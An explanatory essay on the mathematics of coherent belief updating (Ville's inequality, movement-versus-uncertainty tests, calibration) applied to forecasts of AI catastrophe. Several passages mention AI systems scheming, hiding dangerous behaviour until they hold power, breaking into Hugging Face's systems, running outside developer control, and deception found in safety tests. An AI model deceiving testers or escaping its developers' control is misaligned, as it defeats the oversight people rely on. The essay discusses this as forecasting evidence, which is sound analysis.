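Ville's inequality limits the chance that a coherent credence ever rises by a given factor. It is named after Jean Ville, whose 1939 thesis introduced martingales into probability theory. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) explains such results through betting. If a gambler starts with $1, bets at fair odds and never risks more than she has, her chance of ever holding c dollars is at most 1/c. The same bound applies to a credence divided by its starting value, so a credence has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. These limits hold regardless of how many steps the rise takes or how long it lasts.

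A person's credence can be right at the ceiling. The passenger in Grace's river example was at 8% and had an 80% chance of going to 10%. That chance could not have been higher, because 8/10 is 80%.

### The ceiling on a fall

When a credence in catastrophe falls from p to r, the credence in *no* catastrophe rises from 1 − p to 1 − r. The same inequality therefore limits falls:

chance of ever falling to r ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − r)

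| Credence now | Later credence | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% |

A forecaster whose credence is 10% can be almost certain that it will fall to 8%, but a forecaster at 50% can be at most 53% sure that hers will fall to 5%. If she is 90% sure that it will fall to 5%, her credence today should be at most 14.5%, because 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%. Lewis and Demski can therefore defend almost any gentle downward trend, but Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against someone who gives catastrophe even odds and confidently expects to become less worried.

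How likely a fall can be depends on more than its size. The forecaster at 10% can be 91% sure that her estimate will fall to 1%, because she is already 90% sure that no catastrophe is coming and may expect to find out.

### One in five million

Carlsmith applied the ceiling to an estimate by David Thorstad, a philosopher who had reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI risk. Thorstad put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can assign at most a 0.01% chance to it ever rising above 0.2%, and at most a 0.002% chance to it ever reaching 1%.

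Carlsmith imagines such a sceptic meeting GPT-6, being impressed, and starting to feel that the risk is at least 1%. If GPT-6's abilities are what changed the sceptic's mind, the sceptic should earlier have thought it less than one in 50,000 that GPT-6 would be so good. Many sceptics thought nothing of the kind. They had seen AI improve steadily and expected it to continue. For them a single-event version of the ceiling applies:

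P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If a sceptic thought a model at least this impressive was more than 50% likely, seeing one can't double their estimate, which must stay below 0.00004%.

Thorstad's figure is close to the product of the probabilities he gave the six steps in Carlsmith's argument. It is so small mainly because he gave 0.1% to the claim that useful AI systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than tempting ones with the wrong goals, and 0.5% to the claim that the resulting problems will grow until humanity loses power altogether. If he became certain of the first claim and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise a thousandfold, but only to about 0.02%.

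According to Carlsmith, Thorstad has since called the number too generous and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. Carlsmith suspects that this doubt is the deeper disagreement. It does weaken the argument, because the ceiling applies only to people who hold a number as their credence, and Thorstad may not.

Thorstad (2026) remains a sceptic. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he grants that power would help AI systems reach many different goals but denies that they would therefore seize it no matter what. He writes that money would help him too, but he still wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He also argues that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the argument for catastrophe needs.

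Suppose a reader shares both his view and his old number, one in five million, and thinks such a case has a one in 1,000 chance of turning up in the next ten years. Finding one could then raise the reader's credence to 0.02% at most. If it would in fact raise the reader's credence much further, either the one in 1,000 or the one in five million is wrong.

Thorstad's continued scepticism doesn't confirm the number, though, because a person at 5% would also have at least a 90% chance of never reaching 50%. The ceiling also applies to high credences. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can assign at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

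### A fivefold rise in a year

The blogger Liam Robins has published two estimates of P(doom). *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) multiplies his answers to a list of questions about AI, then lowers the result for other reasons, such as the lower estimates of skilled forecasters. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appeared about a year later and gives the old figure as 3.38%. A coherent credence that starts at 3.38% has at most a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%.

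A change with at most a one-in-five chance isn't shocking, but Robins writes that most of the increase came from changing his method, not from new evidence. His answers to the questions implied a risk of 37.5% in 2025, which he reduced more than tenfold, and 42.2% in 2026. The same reductions would have brought the 2026 figure down to about 4%. He reached 17.42% instead because he decided that he had been wrong to reduce his estimate so much.

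A coherent credence of 3.38% can have up to an 85% chance of rising to 4%, so the part of Robins's change that came from his new answers needs no special explanation. The rest is what Carlsmith would call an "oops", so we can't use the old number to judge how surprised Robins should be by it.

### Swinging back and forth

Carlsmith's moods about AI raised the question of how often a coherent credence can swing. A credence of 20% has at most a 67% chance of rising to 30%, and a credence of 30% has at most an 87.5% chance of falling back to 20%. These limits hold regardless of earlier swings, so the chance of a full round trip from 20% is at most the product of the two limits, about 58%.

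| Round trips between 20% and 30% | Highest coherent chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

Small swings are much easier to justify. The chance of ten round trips between 20% and 22% can be as high as 30%. Wide swings are very hard to justify, since the chance of even two round trips between 10% and 50% is at most just over 1%.

The woman who could keep only three of her six considerations in mind went back and forth between 5% and 18% every few days. A coherent person at 5% would put the probability of ever making that round trip five times below 1 in 1,000.

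### The total movement

A second limit applies to total movement, upward and downward combined. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, with credences written as fractions, so a one-percentage-point change adds 0.01², or 0.0001. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define uncertainty as c(1 − c) for a credence of c. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the credence is 50%, and zero when the person is certain either way. They prove that a coherent person's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, and they use this result to test whether real forecasters move too much.

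The proof takes one line of algebra. Let c be the credence this month and c′ the credence next month. Then:

(c′ − c)² = [c(1 − c) − c′(1 − c′)] + (1 − 2c)(c′ − c)

The left side is the month's movement, and the square brackets hold the fall in uncertainty. The last term averages zero, because the person already knows c and the average of c′ − c is zero. So each month's expected movement equals that month's expected fall in uncertainty. Over many months, the falls add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. If the person will eventually learn the answer, the uncertainty at the end is zero, and so:

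expected movement = p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and the claim that both will land heads. The credence starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average of the two is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. If someone revealed both coins at once, the credence would move only once, falling 25 points or rising 75, and the average movement would still be 3/16.

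Skew changes how much each update contributes to the total expected movement. When an update has two possible outcomes, the larger change's share of the expected movement is its size divided by the sum of the two sizes. For the forecaster watching for a warning incident, a quiet month would lower her estimate by 0.15 points and an incident would raise it by 30, so the incident accounted for 99.5% of the first month's expected movement. Her long run of small cuts adds very little to the total.

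Neither limit applies to an expected date, because dates aren't bounded the way credences are bounded by 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be very likely for a coherent person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. So if a forecaster's expected date for general AI has jumped back and forth by ten years several times, that alone isn't enough to conclude that the forecaster is incoherent.

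### One point at a time

Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a credence in "doom" that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. The expected sum of squared changes is 0.25, and each step adds 0.0001, so the credence takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week.

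Other starting points and step sizes give other averages:

| Credence now | Expected movement | One-point steps | Five-point steps | Ten-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 900 | 36 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 99 | – | – |

These averages can mislead. A person at 1% who moves in one-point steps has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step, but a few very long paths bring the average up to 99 steps.

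Lawrence, a commenter, replied with a different model that also starts at 50%. If doom comes, it is equally likely to come in any week of the next ten years, and there is no other evidence. Each week without doom then lowers the credence by about a tenth of a point on average. The credence moves by more than a point only in the week doom arrives, if it does, so the expected number of such weeks is one half.

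Both models have an expected movement of 0.25. In Lawrence's model, half of the futures avoid doom, and each of these contains about 520 small falls in credence whose squares add up to less than 0.001. Almost all of the 0.25 comes from a single large jump in each of the other futures. Conservation of expected evidence is consistent with both a credence that moves every day and one that barely moves until the end.

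Kwa did not mean the 2,500 steps as a forecast, because he expected some large updates, which would leave less movement for small ones. His practical claim was that ideal market prices would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. Over ten years, that means 260 one-point moves, with a total movement of 0.026. At 50%, this is only about a tenth of the expected movement, which leaves the rest for larger jumps. For a sceptic at 1%, the same 260 moves would be more than two and a half times the expected total. How often people should move by a point therefore depends heavily on where they start.

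How often a credence should move also depends on how long the question runs. If every update is one percentage point, someone at 10% on a question that runs to 2100 can expect 900 updates over about 74 years, or roughly one a month.

When a commenter objected that real evidence comes in bursts, Kwa pointed to the stock market. Stock indexes move by 10% in a week only a couple of times a decade, but they often move by 1%. This shows that rare large jumps and frequent small moves can occur together. The example is weaker evidence that news about AI catastrophe follows the same pattern, because companies produce earnings and sales figures all the time, and nothing comparable measures how close the world is to catastrophe.

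Kwa and Lawrence later posted a joint statement. They agreed that credences move by one point in most weeks under some reasonable models but not under others. They also agreed that Lawrence's all-or-nothing model almost never fits a sufficiently smart person, who would find some evidence along the way, and that the best forecasters make many small updates and become less accurate when their forecasts are rounded. Lawrence remained unsure whether most people learn enough about AI in a week to justify a one-point move. Neither advised anyone to aim for a certain number of updates.

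Another reader applied the argument to their own estimate, which often moved by five points within one to three weeks. The reader thought most of these moves came from rethinking the arguments rather than from news. A person who starts at 50% can expect to make about 100 five-point moves before the question is settled, or ten a year if that takes ten years. At one move every two weeks, the reader would make 26 a year and reach 100 in less than four years. The reader concluded that this was too much updating, which seems right unless the question will be settled in much less than ten years.

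### Which pattern fits AI

Small, frequent updates make sense if evidence about danger comes out gradually. Kwa describes how this might happen after the release of a model such as GPT-5. The company publishes test scores, and a few weeks later the public can try the model and see whether it obviously pursues goals of its own. Users then build tools that reveal what it can really do. Over the following months, safety researchers check whether a weaker model can catch it scheming, and a year later, others examine the inner workings of a similar model that anyone can download. Each finding could be better or worse than expected, so each should change people's estimates a little.

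But much of this evidence is about what AI can do. It changes a person's credence in catastrophe only to the extent that they think greater capability makes AI more dangerous. A sceptic like Thorstad, who doubts that link, can follow every release closely and barely update.

A single jump in credence makes sense if Carlsmith's "King Lear problems" are common and dangerous systems behave well until they have power, since nearly all the movement would then come at the end. Robins thinks the past year has counted against this picture. Companies and officials noticed incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests to him that the risks will emerge gradually. He is probably right that people will see more incidents. It's less clear that the most dangerous systems will be among those caught, because a system caught breaking out wasn't good enough at hiding it.

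Even a dramatic incident may justify only a small update if people expected it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. Robins reports that the median superforecaster in the same survey gave a 2.4% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

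A forecaster who holds both of the superforecasters' medians gives the smaller disaster a 70% chance and the larger one 2.4%. If the smaller disaster happens, her credence in the larger one can rise to at most 3.4% (2.4/0.7). Even if the larger disaster could come only after the smaller one, learning whether the smaller one had happened would account for only about 1% of her total expected movement. The rest must come from things she now considers unlikely, such as evidence that would take her to 50%, which she can give at most a 4.8% chance.

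People can check whether they change their credence about as often as their own expectations about evidence imply. The expected movement over a period also equals the variance of the credence at the end of it, which is the average squared distance from today's value. Suppose a forecaster at 10% says that the important evidence will stay hidden for years, and that in five years she will typically be about three points from where she is now. Her expected movement is 0.03², or 0.0009, which is enough for nine one-point moves, or one every six or seven months. If she instead moves by a point every week, her movement over the five years will be 0.026. To justify that, she would have to expect to end up typically about 16 points from 10%.

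## Which statistical tests can tell skew from bias

An observer usually sees only a forecaster's published numbers, and has to decide whether a run of small falls comes from skewed updates or from a bias. Counting the rises and falls doesn't answer this, because it tests only whether they are equally likely, which coherence doesn't require. If they were equally likely, twelve falls in a row would have a 1 in 4,096 chance. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis that gives less than a 5% chance to a result as extreme as the one observed, so they would reject this one. But the forecaster who watches for a warning incident has a 94% chance of twelve falls in her first year, even though she makes no mistakes.

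Coherence does require an average change of zero, so the observer might test the average of her changes instead. The usual test, the t-test, divides the average by its standard error, which estimates from the spread of the data how far the average could be off by chance. In a quiet year, her monthly falls are all between 0.13 and 0.15 points. They average 0.14 points with a standard error of 0.002, so the average is about 70 standard errors from zero. A little over two would be enough to reject an average change of zero.

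The t-test fails because it estimates the spread from a year in which the rare event didn't happen. The 30-point jump that event would cause accounts for almost all the spread in her possible changes. With the jump included, the standard error over twelve months is about 0.6 points, so an average fall of 0.14 points is well within chance variation.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops tests that take the size of belief changes into account. In the 2019 version, Augenblick and Rabin prove that any record of credences can be shrunk and shifted into one that some coherent person would almost certainly produce. Any test that ignores scale must therefore either reject nobody or reject some coherent people. Counting and the t-test both ignore scale, since they give the same result if every change becomes a hundred times smaller.

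### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's main test uses the rule that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For each period, the observer subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement, then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. They also divide total movement by the total fall in uncertainty, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

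For a single period, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (1 − 2c)(c′ − c), the term that averages zero in the proof of that rule. It is positive when the credence moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away. The test therefore detects people whose credences tend to drift back toward 50%, as happens when they overreact, or away from it, as happens when they underreact. When the credence starts at exactly 50%, the difference is zero wherever it moves next, so someone who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, although their average update is 25 percentage points.

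Augenblick and Rabin compared this test with two others on simulated forecasters whose faults they knew. The drift test checks whether the average change is zero, and the correlation test checks whether each change helps to predict the next. Each simulated forecaster received a series of signals that were right 75% of the time. The table gives the chance that each test detected the fault in a set of 100 records:

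| Fault | Movement test | Correlation test | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new signals too little weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives new signals too much weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives earlier evidence too little weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Gives earlier evidence too much weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is correct | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The tests should reject a sound forecaster about 5% of the time, so a rejection rate near 5% means the test found nothing. If a critic thinks someone's estimate started too low and has been catching up ever since, they are describing the last fault. Detecting it requires the drift test, which still missed it about half the time and did worst on all the other faults.

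The correlation test in the table adjusts for the fact that credences near 0 or 1 tend to change less. A simple correlation test without this adjustment rejected coherent forecasters 67% of the time.

### The politician who might make a gaffe

The movement test can also go wrong. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe during the campaign. If the chance of a gaffe is φ each day and T days remain, a coherent observer's credence that he will win is (1 − φ)ᵀ.

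Suppose the campaign lasts 100 days and he starts with a 50% chance of winning, so φ is about 0.7%. Each day without a gaffe raises the credence, by 0.35 percentage points at first and by 0.7 near the end. If he wins, the credence has risen 100 times in a row. The total movement is only 0.0026, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.25.

After the first day, every rise moves the credence further from 50%, so the movement test records 99 negative differences. An observer who applied the test to this one record would wrongly conclude that a perfect Bayesian is biased. Checking the credence every hour would only make this false result look more certain.

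One record of tiny moves therefore can't show that a forecaster is incoherent. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, however small the total movement, a coherent person who starts at 50% can have nearly a 50% chance of moving that little before learning the answer. For someone who starts at 10%, the chance can be nearly 90%. But one record can show incoherence if it contains too much movement. A coherent person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total above about 2.07, which would take more than 200 ten-point moves.

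To avoid false rejections, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the movement test only when total movement across all the records is at least 3. They chose this rule of thumb by simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of coherent updates. When total movement was 3, the test's false rejection rate was below 10% in 97% of the mixtures.

For settled questions, the observer can add up the starting uncertainties instead. A total of 3 takes 12 questions that start at 50%, 34 at 10%, or about 300 at 1%. Even a total of 3 may be too small for very skewed updates. The mixtures that still caused problems included large, lopsided moves from credences near 0 or 1, and some produced many false rejections even when total movement was above 5.

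### What the tests find in real forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who made almost 600,000 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, so the excess movement was partly a personal trait. Among the more active forecasters, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71.

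Across some 286,000 sporting events, prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% too much when Augenblick and Rabin dropped the smallest trades. The overall excess was small because prices moved too much early in the games and too little later, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 forecasters from the tournament that also supplied the volunteers' data. The most accurate forecasters made small, frequent updates and were also the best calibrated. Those who made large, infrequent updates were the least accurate and the worst calibrated. Forecasters who made small updates had better first forecasts and so had less to correct. Updating often was associated with better last forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues compared movement with uncertainty, only the forecasters who made small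 updates moved by about the right amount.

As a second check, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as though each update had been larger or smaller. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved the accuracy of the last forecasts by 0.3%, and making them smaller reduced it by up to 4%. By this measure, people slightly underreacted, even though their forecasts moved too much overall. Both can be true of someone who shifts back and forth in response to minor news but still ends up moving less than the evidence supports.

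Skilled forecasters therefore tend to update in small steps, but taking small steps does not make a forecaster skilled. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply in fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. A forecaster waiting for a rare warning is in a similar position, and if the warning comes, she is wrong to change her estimate only a little.

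The tests can also mislead when the record is a crowd average. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes how an average that includes old forecasts can drift after news arrives. Suppose 100 people are at 50%, and news arrives that should move them all to 10%. If a different five return to the site each day and make the whole update at once, the average falls by two points a day for twenty days. The crowd then looks slow to update, even though each person updated fully on seeing the news.

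### Weak signals and strong ones

The Betfair pattern, with too much movement early and too little late, may come from how people judge the strength of evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran an experiment in which 500 people started at 50% and saw signals of 16 different strengths. People moved their estimates too far when the correct probability was below about 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%. They treated the weakest signals as roughly twice as strong as they were.

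Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers. If S is the strength of a signal, measured as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, people responded as though its strength were:

0.88 × S^0.76

For the forecaster watching for a warning incident, a quiet month is a very weak signal and an incident is a strong one. The table shows what would happen to her 10% credence if she followed this formula:

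| What she observes | Correct credence | Credence with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet month | 9.85% | 9.65% |
| Twelve quiet months | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| An incident in the first month | 40% | 30% |

In quiet months, her credence would fall more than twice as far as it should, and her rare jump would be a third too small. Both errors make her average update too low, so they don't cancel out. In the first month, her credence would fall by about 0.25 points on average. In a quiet year, an observer would see the same smooth decline as before, only steeper, and couldn't tell that it was too steep without knowing how likely an incident was.

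The formula may not apply when nothing happens, though, because people in the experiment saw a signal, whereas the forecaster has to notice the lack of one. Many of the students who waited for the imaginary bus ignored its absence, and merger investors also seemed to give too little weight to the absence of news. A forecaster who did the same would lower her estimate too slowly.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in markets, using the time left before a question was settled to gauge the strength of the news. Prices in sports betting and S&P 500 index options moved too much when settlement was far off. In the last two weeks before expiry, option prices moved too little or about the right amount. Testing early and late periods separately can therefore reveal errors that a test of the total would miss.

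A jump that looks too small may also come from distrust. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that people who seem to misuse evidence may be updating correctly on the assumption that its source is unreliable. Rare reports raise the most doubt. For example, an email from a colleague asking for money may make you suspect a scam because such requests are so unusual.

Suppose the forecaster is 99% sure that her source reports incidents accurately. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worthless and reports an incident in half of all months, regardless of what happened. This doubt cuts the likelihood ratio of a report from 6 to about 3, so a report raises her estimate from 10% to only 25%. The doubt hardly changes her response to a month without a report. If the source is reliable, her jumps will look too small to an observer who trusts it more, even though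 she has used Bayes' rule correctly.

### Language models and noisy reports

Human forecasters rarely leave enough records for these tests, but a language model can produce as many as researchers want. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed in it from 0 to 1.

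For each set-up, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to the updates:

update = slope × earlier credence + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score. A coherent forecaster's average update is zero at every starting credence, so the expected slope is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to move up more, or down less, than low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. These covered six models, three subjects and three kinds of instruction, including one that told the model to challenge its first opinion.

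On forecasting questions, the average slope was 0.037, so at each step of reasoning, a credence of 90% gained about three percentage points relative to a credence of 10%. Higher scores were also associated with less accurate forecasts on these questions.

The paper by He and colleagues says the rule means that nobody should be able to predict the *direction* of an update, but its equation is about the average update. They considered a regression that used only the direction and rejected it because it ignored size and gave results that seemed random. Their test therefore matches the rule better than their summary does, and a positive score doesn't simply mean that a model's updates were more likely to go in one direction.

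The score can still miss bias or flag coherent updating. A model that raised every credence by five points would score zero, because the constant in the equation would account for the whole increase. A coherent observer of the politician who never makes a gaffe would have a positive score, because each day's rise is the same fraction of the current credence and so grows with it. That slope would disappear, on average, only if the sample also included enough politicians who did make gaffes.

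Noise causes a different problem. Imagine a woman whose credence stays at 10%, but who reports 8% or 12% at random. Her next report is lower on average after 12% and higher after 8%, so she seems to overreact and then correct herself, although her credence never changes.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise in an agent's reports affects both the Martingale Score and the movement test. Noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected movement at every step and pushes the slope below zero. In the paper's simulation, a perfectly rational agent with noisy reports had a slope of −0.035, which made it look overreactive.

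Relating each change to an earlier report that wasn't used to calculate it removes the noise from the slope. In the example, the change from the woman's second report to her third tends to reverse any error in the second, but is unrelated to the error in the first. With this correction, the rational agent's slope was 0.002, close enough to zero that the difference could be chance. The method works only if the errors in different reports are independent, so it wouldn't remove the effect of a bad mood that lasted through several reports.

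After the correction, the five language models that Akke and colleagues tested still overreacted. These models chose laboratory experiments and received new results at each step, whereas the models in the earlier study only reasoned about the information they already had. That difference may explain why one study found overreaction and the other found entrenchment. Independent noise can't explain the entrenchment, because it lowers the score rather than raising it.

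Noise might explain some of the 20% excess movement among the human forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 points at a true credence of 50% to produce all of it, which they consider implausibly large. They also argue that if people's real beliefs fluctuate at random by that much, the fluctuation is a fault that a test should detect.

### How many quiet years it takes

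Even with perfect reports, an observer needs many questions to show that a forecaster's rare jumps are imaginary. Suppose she follows n independent questions and gives each a 94% chance of a quiet year. If she is right, the chance that every question stays quiet is 0.94ⁿ. For a total absence of jumps to be significant at the 5% level, this must be below 0.05:

n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.94) ≈ 48.4

The observer needs 49 questions. If the chance of a quiet year is 90%, 29 are enough, but if it is 99%, the observer needs 299. Dividing 3 by the chance of a jump gives approximately the number needed.

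The likelihood ratio from one quiet year was only 1.06 to 1 in favour of the view that the jump could never happen. If 49 independent questions all stay quiet, the ratio multiplies to about 21 to 1. But if a forecaster gives each question a 6% chance of a jump and the true chance is 3%, all 49 will stay quiet only 22% of the time. The observer would usually see at least one jump and have no grounds, on this test, to reject her figure.

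The questions also have to be independent. Fifty people watching for the same warning incident provide one test, because they will all see it or all miss it. Fifty questions that depend on the same court ruling have the same problem.

Economists call this difficulty a peso problem, after the Mexican bank deposits whose high interest rates looked like a mistake until the peso fell in 1976. It arises when people rightly allow for a rare event that doesn't occur in the period under study, so their expectations look biased. If investors had given devaluation a 10% chance each year, an economist would have needed 29 years without a devaluation to reject that figure at the 5% level, but the fixed exchange rate lasted only a little over twenty.

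Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing beliefs that the rare event doesn't affect. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, did this with options on the S&P 500. Option prices imply probabilities for different returns, although investors' aversion to risk distorts them. For pairs of neighbouring five-point ranges, Augenblick and Lazarus tracked the implied probability that the return would land in the first, given that it landed in either. Fear of a crash can't easily explain large swings in this probability when both ranges are ordinary gains.

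The probabilities still moved so much that only implausibly strong risk aversion among investors could justify the movement. Under the stricter version of the test, no level of risk aversion was enough in many cases. The same approach could work for a forecaster who excuses a long decline by appealing to a rare jump, if an observer examined her forecasts on questions that the jump wouldn't affect.

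### Checking early and late forecasts

Calibration is a more direct test once enough questions have been settled. For example, an observer collects all the forecasts of 10% and checks whether about 10% of those events happened. Lewis would judge forecasters by their calibration rather than by the shape of their trends. Comparing early forecasts with late ones helps show where an error is.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the event happens in 200 of them. Halfway through, 900 questions have been quiet and 100 have produced alarming news. The event goes on to happen in 135 of the quiet cases (15%) and 65 of the alarming ones (65%). Three forecasters might give these numbers:

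| Forecaster | Early forecast | Late forecast, quiet cases | Late forecast, alarming cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Started too high | 30% | 15% | 65% |
| Moves only halfway | 20% | 17.5% | 42.5% |

Calibration can tell the three forecasters apart, but counting upward and downward updates can't, because all three lower their forecasts on 900 of 1,000 questions. The one who started too high is poorly calibrated early and well calibrated late, with an average update of minus 10 points. The one who moves only halfway is well calibrated early and poorly calibrated late, but the drift test would miss him because his average update is zero.

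The alarming questions provide much stronger evidence of bias than the quiet ones, even though there are only a ninth as many. For the forecaster who moves halfway, the error on the 900 quiet questions is 2.5 points, about two standard errors from zero. The error on the 100 alarming questions is 22.5 points, about four and a half standard errors from zero.

Good calibration doesn't prove that someone updates well. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest signal. If each signal is right 75% of the time and the two answers start out equally likely, her forecast moves back and forth between 25% and 75%. She is well calibrated, since events she puts at 75% happen 75% of the time. But she never becomes more certain, and the movement test would detect that her forecasts move far too much.

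Poor calibration doesn't prove irrationality either. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, so an observer should work out how much miscalibration to expect from them before judging a forecaster irrational. Suppose fifty events will all happen if a treaty collapses and none will happen if it holds, and a forecaster correctly gives each event a 10% chance. There is a 90% chance that none will happen, and an observer who treated the events as independent would then conclude that her 10% had been too high.

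## How to tell skew from bias in AI risk estimates

Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many settled questions, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a single question that may stay open for decades. If the catastrophe happens, probably nobody will be able to score the forecasts. If the century ends without one, that outcome favours a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 30% by only 1.4 to 1 (0.99/0.70). An observer therefore has to look at how the forecaster reasons and how well they did on related questions that have been settled.

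A forecaster's record on questions that have already been settled, such as those on AI benchmarks and hydrogen prices, is weak evidence about whether to trust their estimate of AI catastrophe. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. The people who did best on those questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the people who did worst, with all the correlations close to zero.

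An observer can still check whether the forecaster named the balancing jump in advance, whether they count evidence in both directions, and whether the size of each fall matches the likelihood ratio of the evidence behind it. If the estimate rose, the observer can also check whether the cause was something the forecaster hadn't expected.

### Two forecasters with the same numbers

Suppose Ruth and Colin each publish a yearly estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Both start at 10% and publish 8.5%, 7.2%, 6.0% and 5.1% over the next four years. Because their published numbers are identical, no statistical test of those numbers could distinguish Ruth from Colin.

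Before she started, Ruth wrote in a note that, like the forecaster who watched for a warning incident, she would watch for an AI system running for a week outside its developer's control. She gave this a 20% chance each year if catastrophe is coming and a 4% chance if it isn't. An incident in the first year would therefore multiply her odds by five and raise her estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 36%. A year without one would multiply her odds by 0.80/0.96, or five-sixths, and lower her estimate to 8.5%.

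Colin wrote nothing in advance. Each year he explains his cut by saying that people had warned about the latest AI models, the models came out, and nothing terrible happened.

### Was the jump on paper?

An observer can check Ruth's estimates for bias using only her note. She gave an overall chance of 5.6% to an incident in the first year, which would raise her risk estimate by 25.7 points, and 94.4% to no incident, which would lower it by 1.5 points. Weighted by those chances, the rise and the fall balance, so her expected change is about zero.

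If someone asks Colin after four years what could have increased his estimate, he can say that a disaster would have raised it to 100%. To balance his first cut, such a disaster would have needed a 1.7% chance of happening that year. He can calculate that figure now, so nothing stops him from choosing it as his answer.

A vague note is almost as bad as none, because its writer can decide after an event whether it counts. Someone who had promised to react to "a serious loss of control" could have done this when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Under Ruth's definition, they would only need to find out whether a copy ran outside OpenAI's control for a week.

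Groups can also write down in advance how much their estimate would jump. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. It was 10% if progress is rapid and AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

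Suppose an expert agrees with both medians, so she puts the risk at 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. If she gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance and, for simplicity, treats the slow one as the only alternative, her estimate today should be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. In 2030 her estimate should be 10% or 2%, depending on which scenario occurred, unless something else she has learned changes it. Anyone can check that estimate against what she said earlier.

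### Does evidence count in both directions?

Colin also discussed safety tests in his explanations. In his second year, testers looked for deception in a leading model and found none, which he said supported his cut. In his third year they found some, and he said laboratory tests are artificial.

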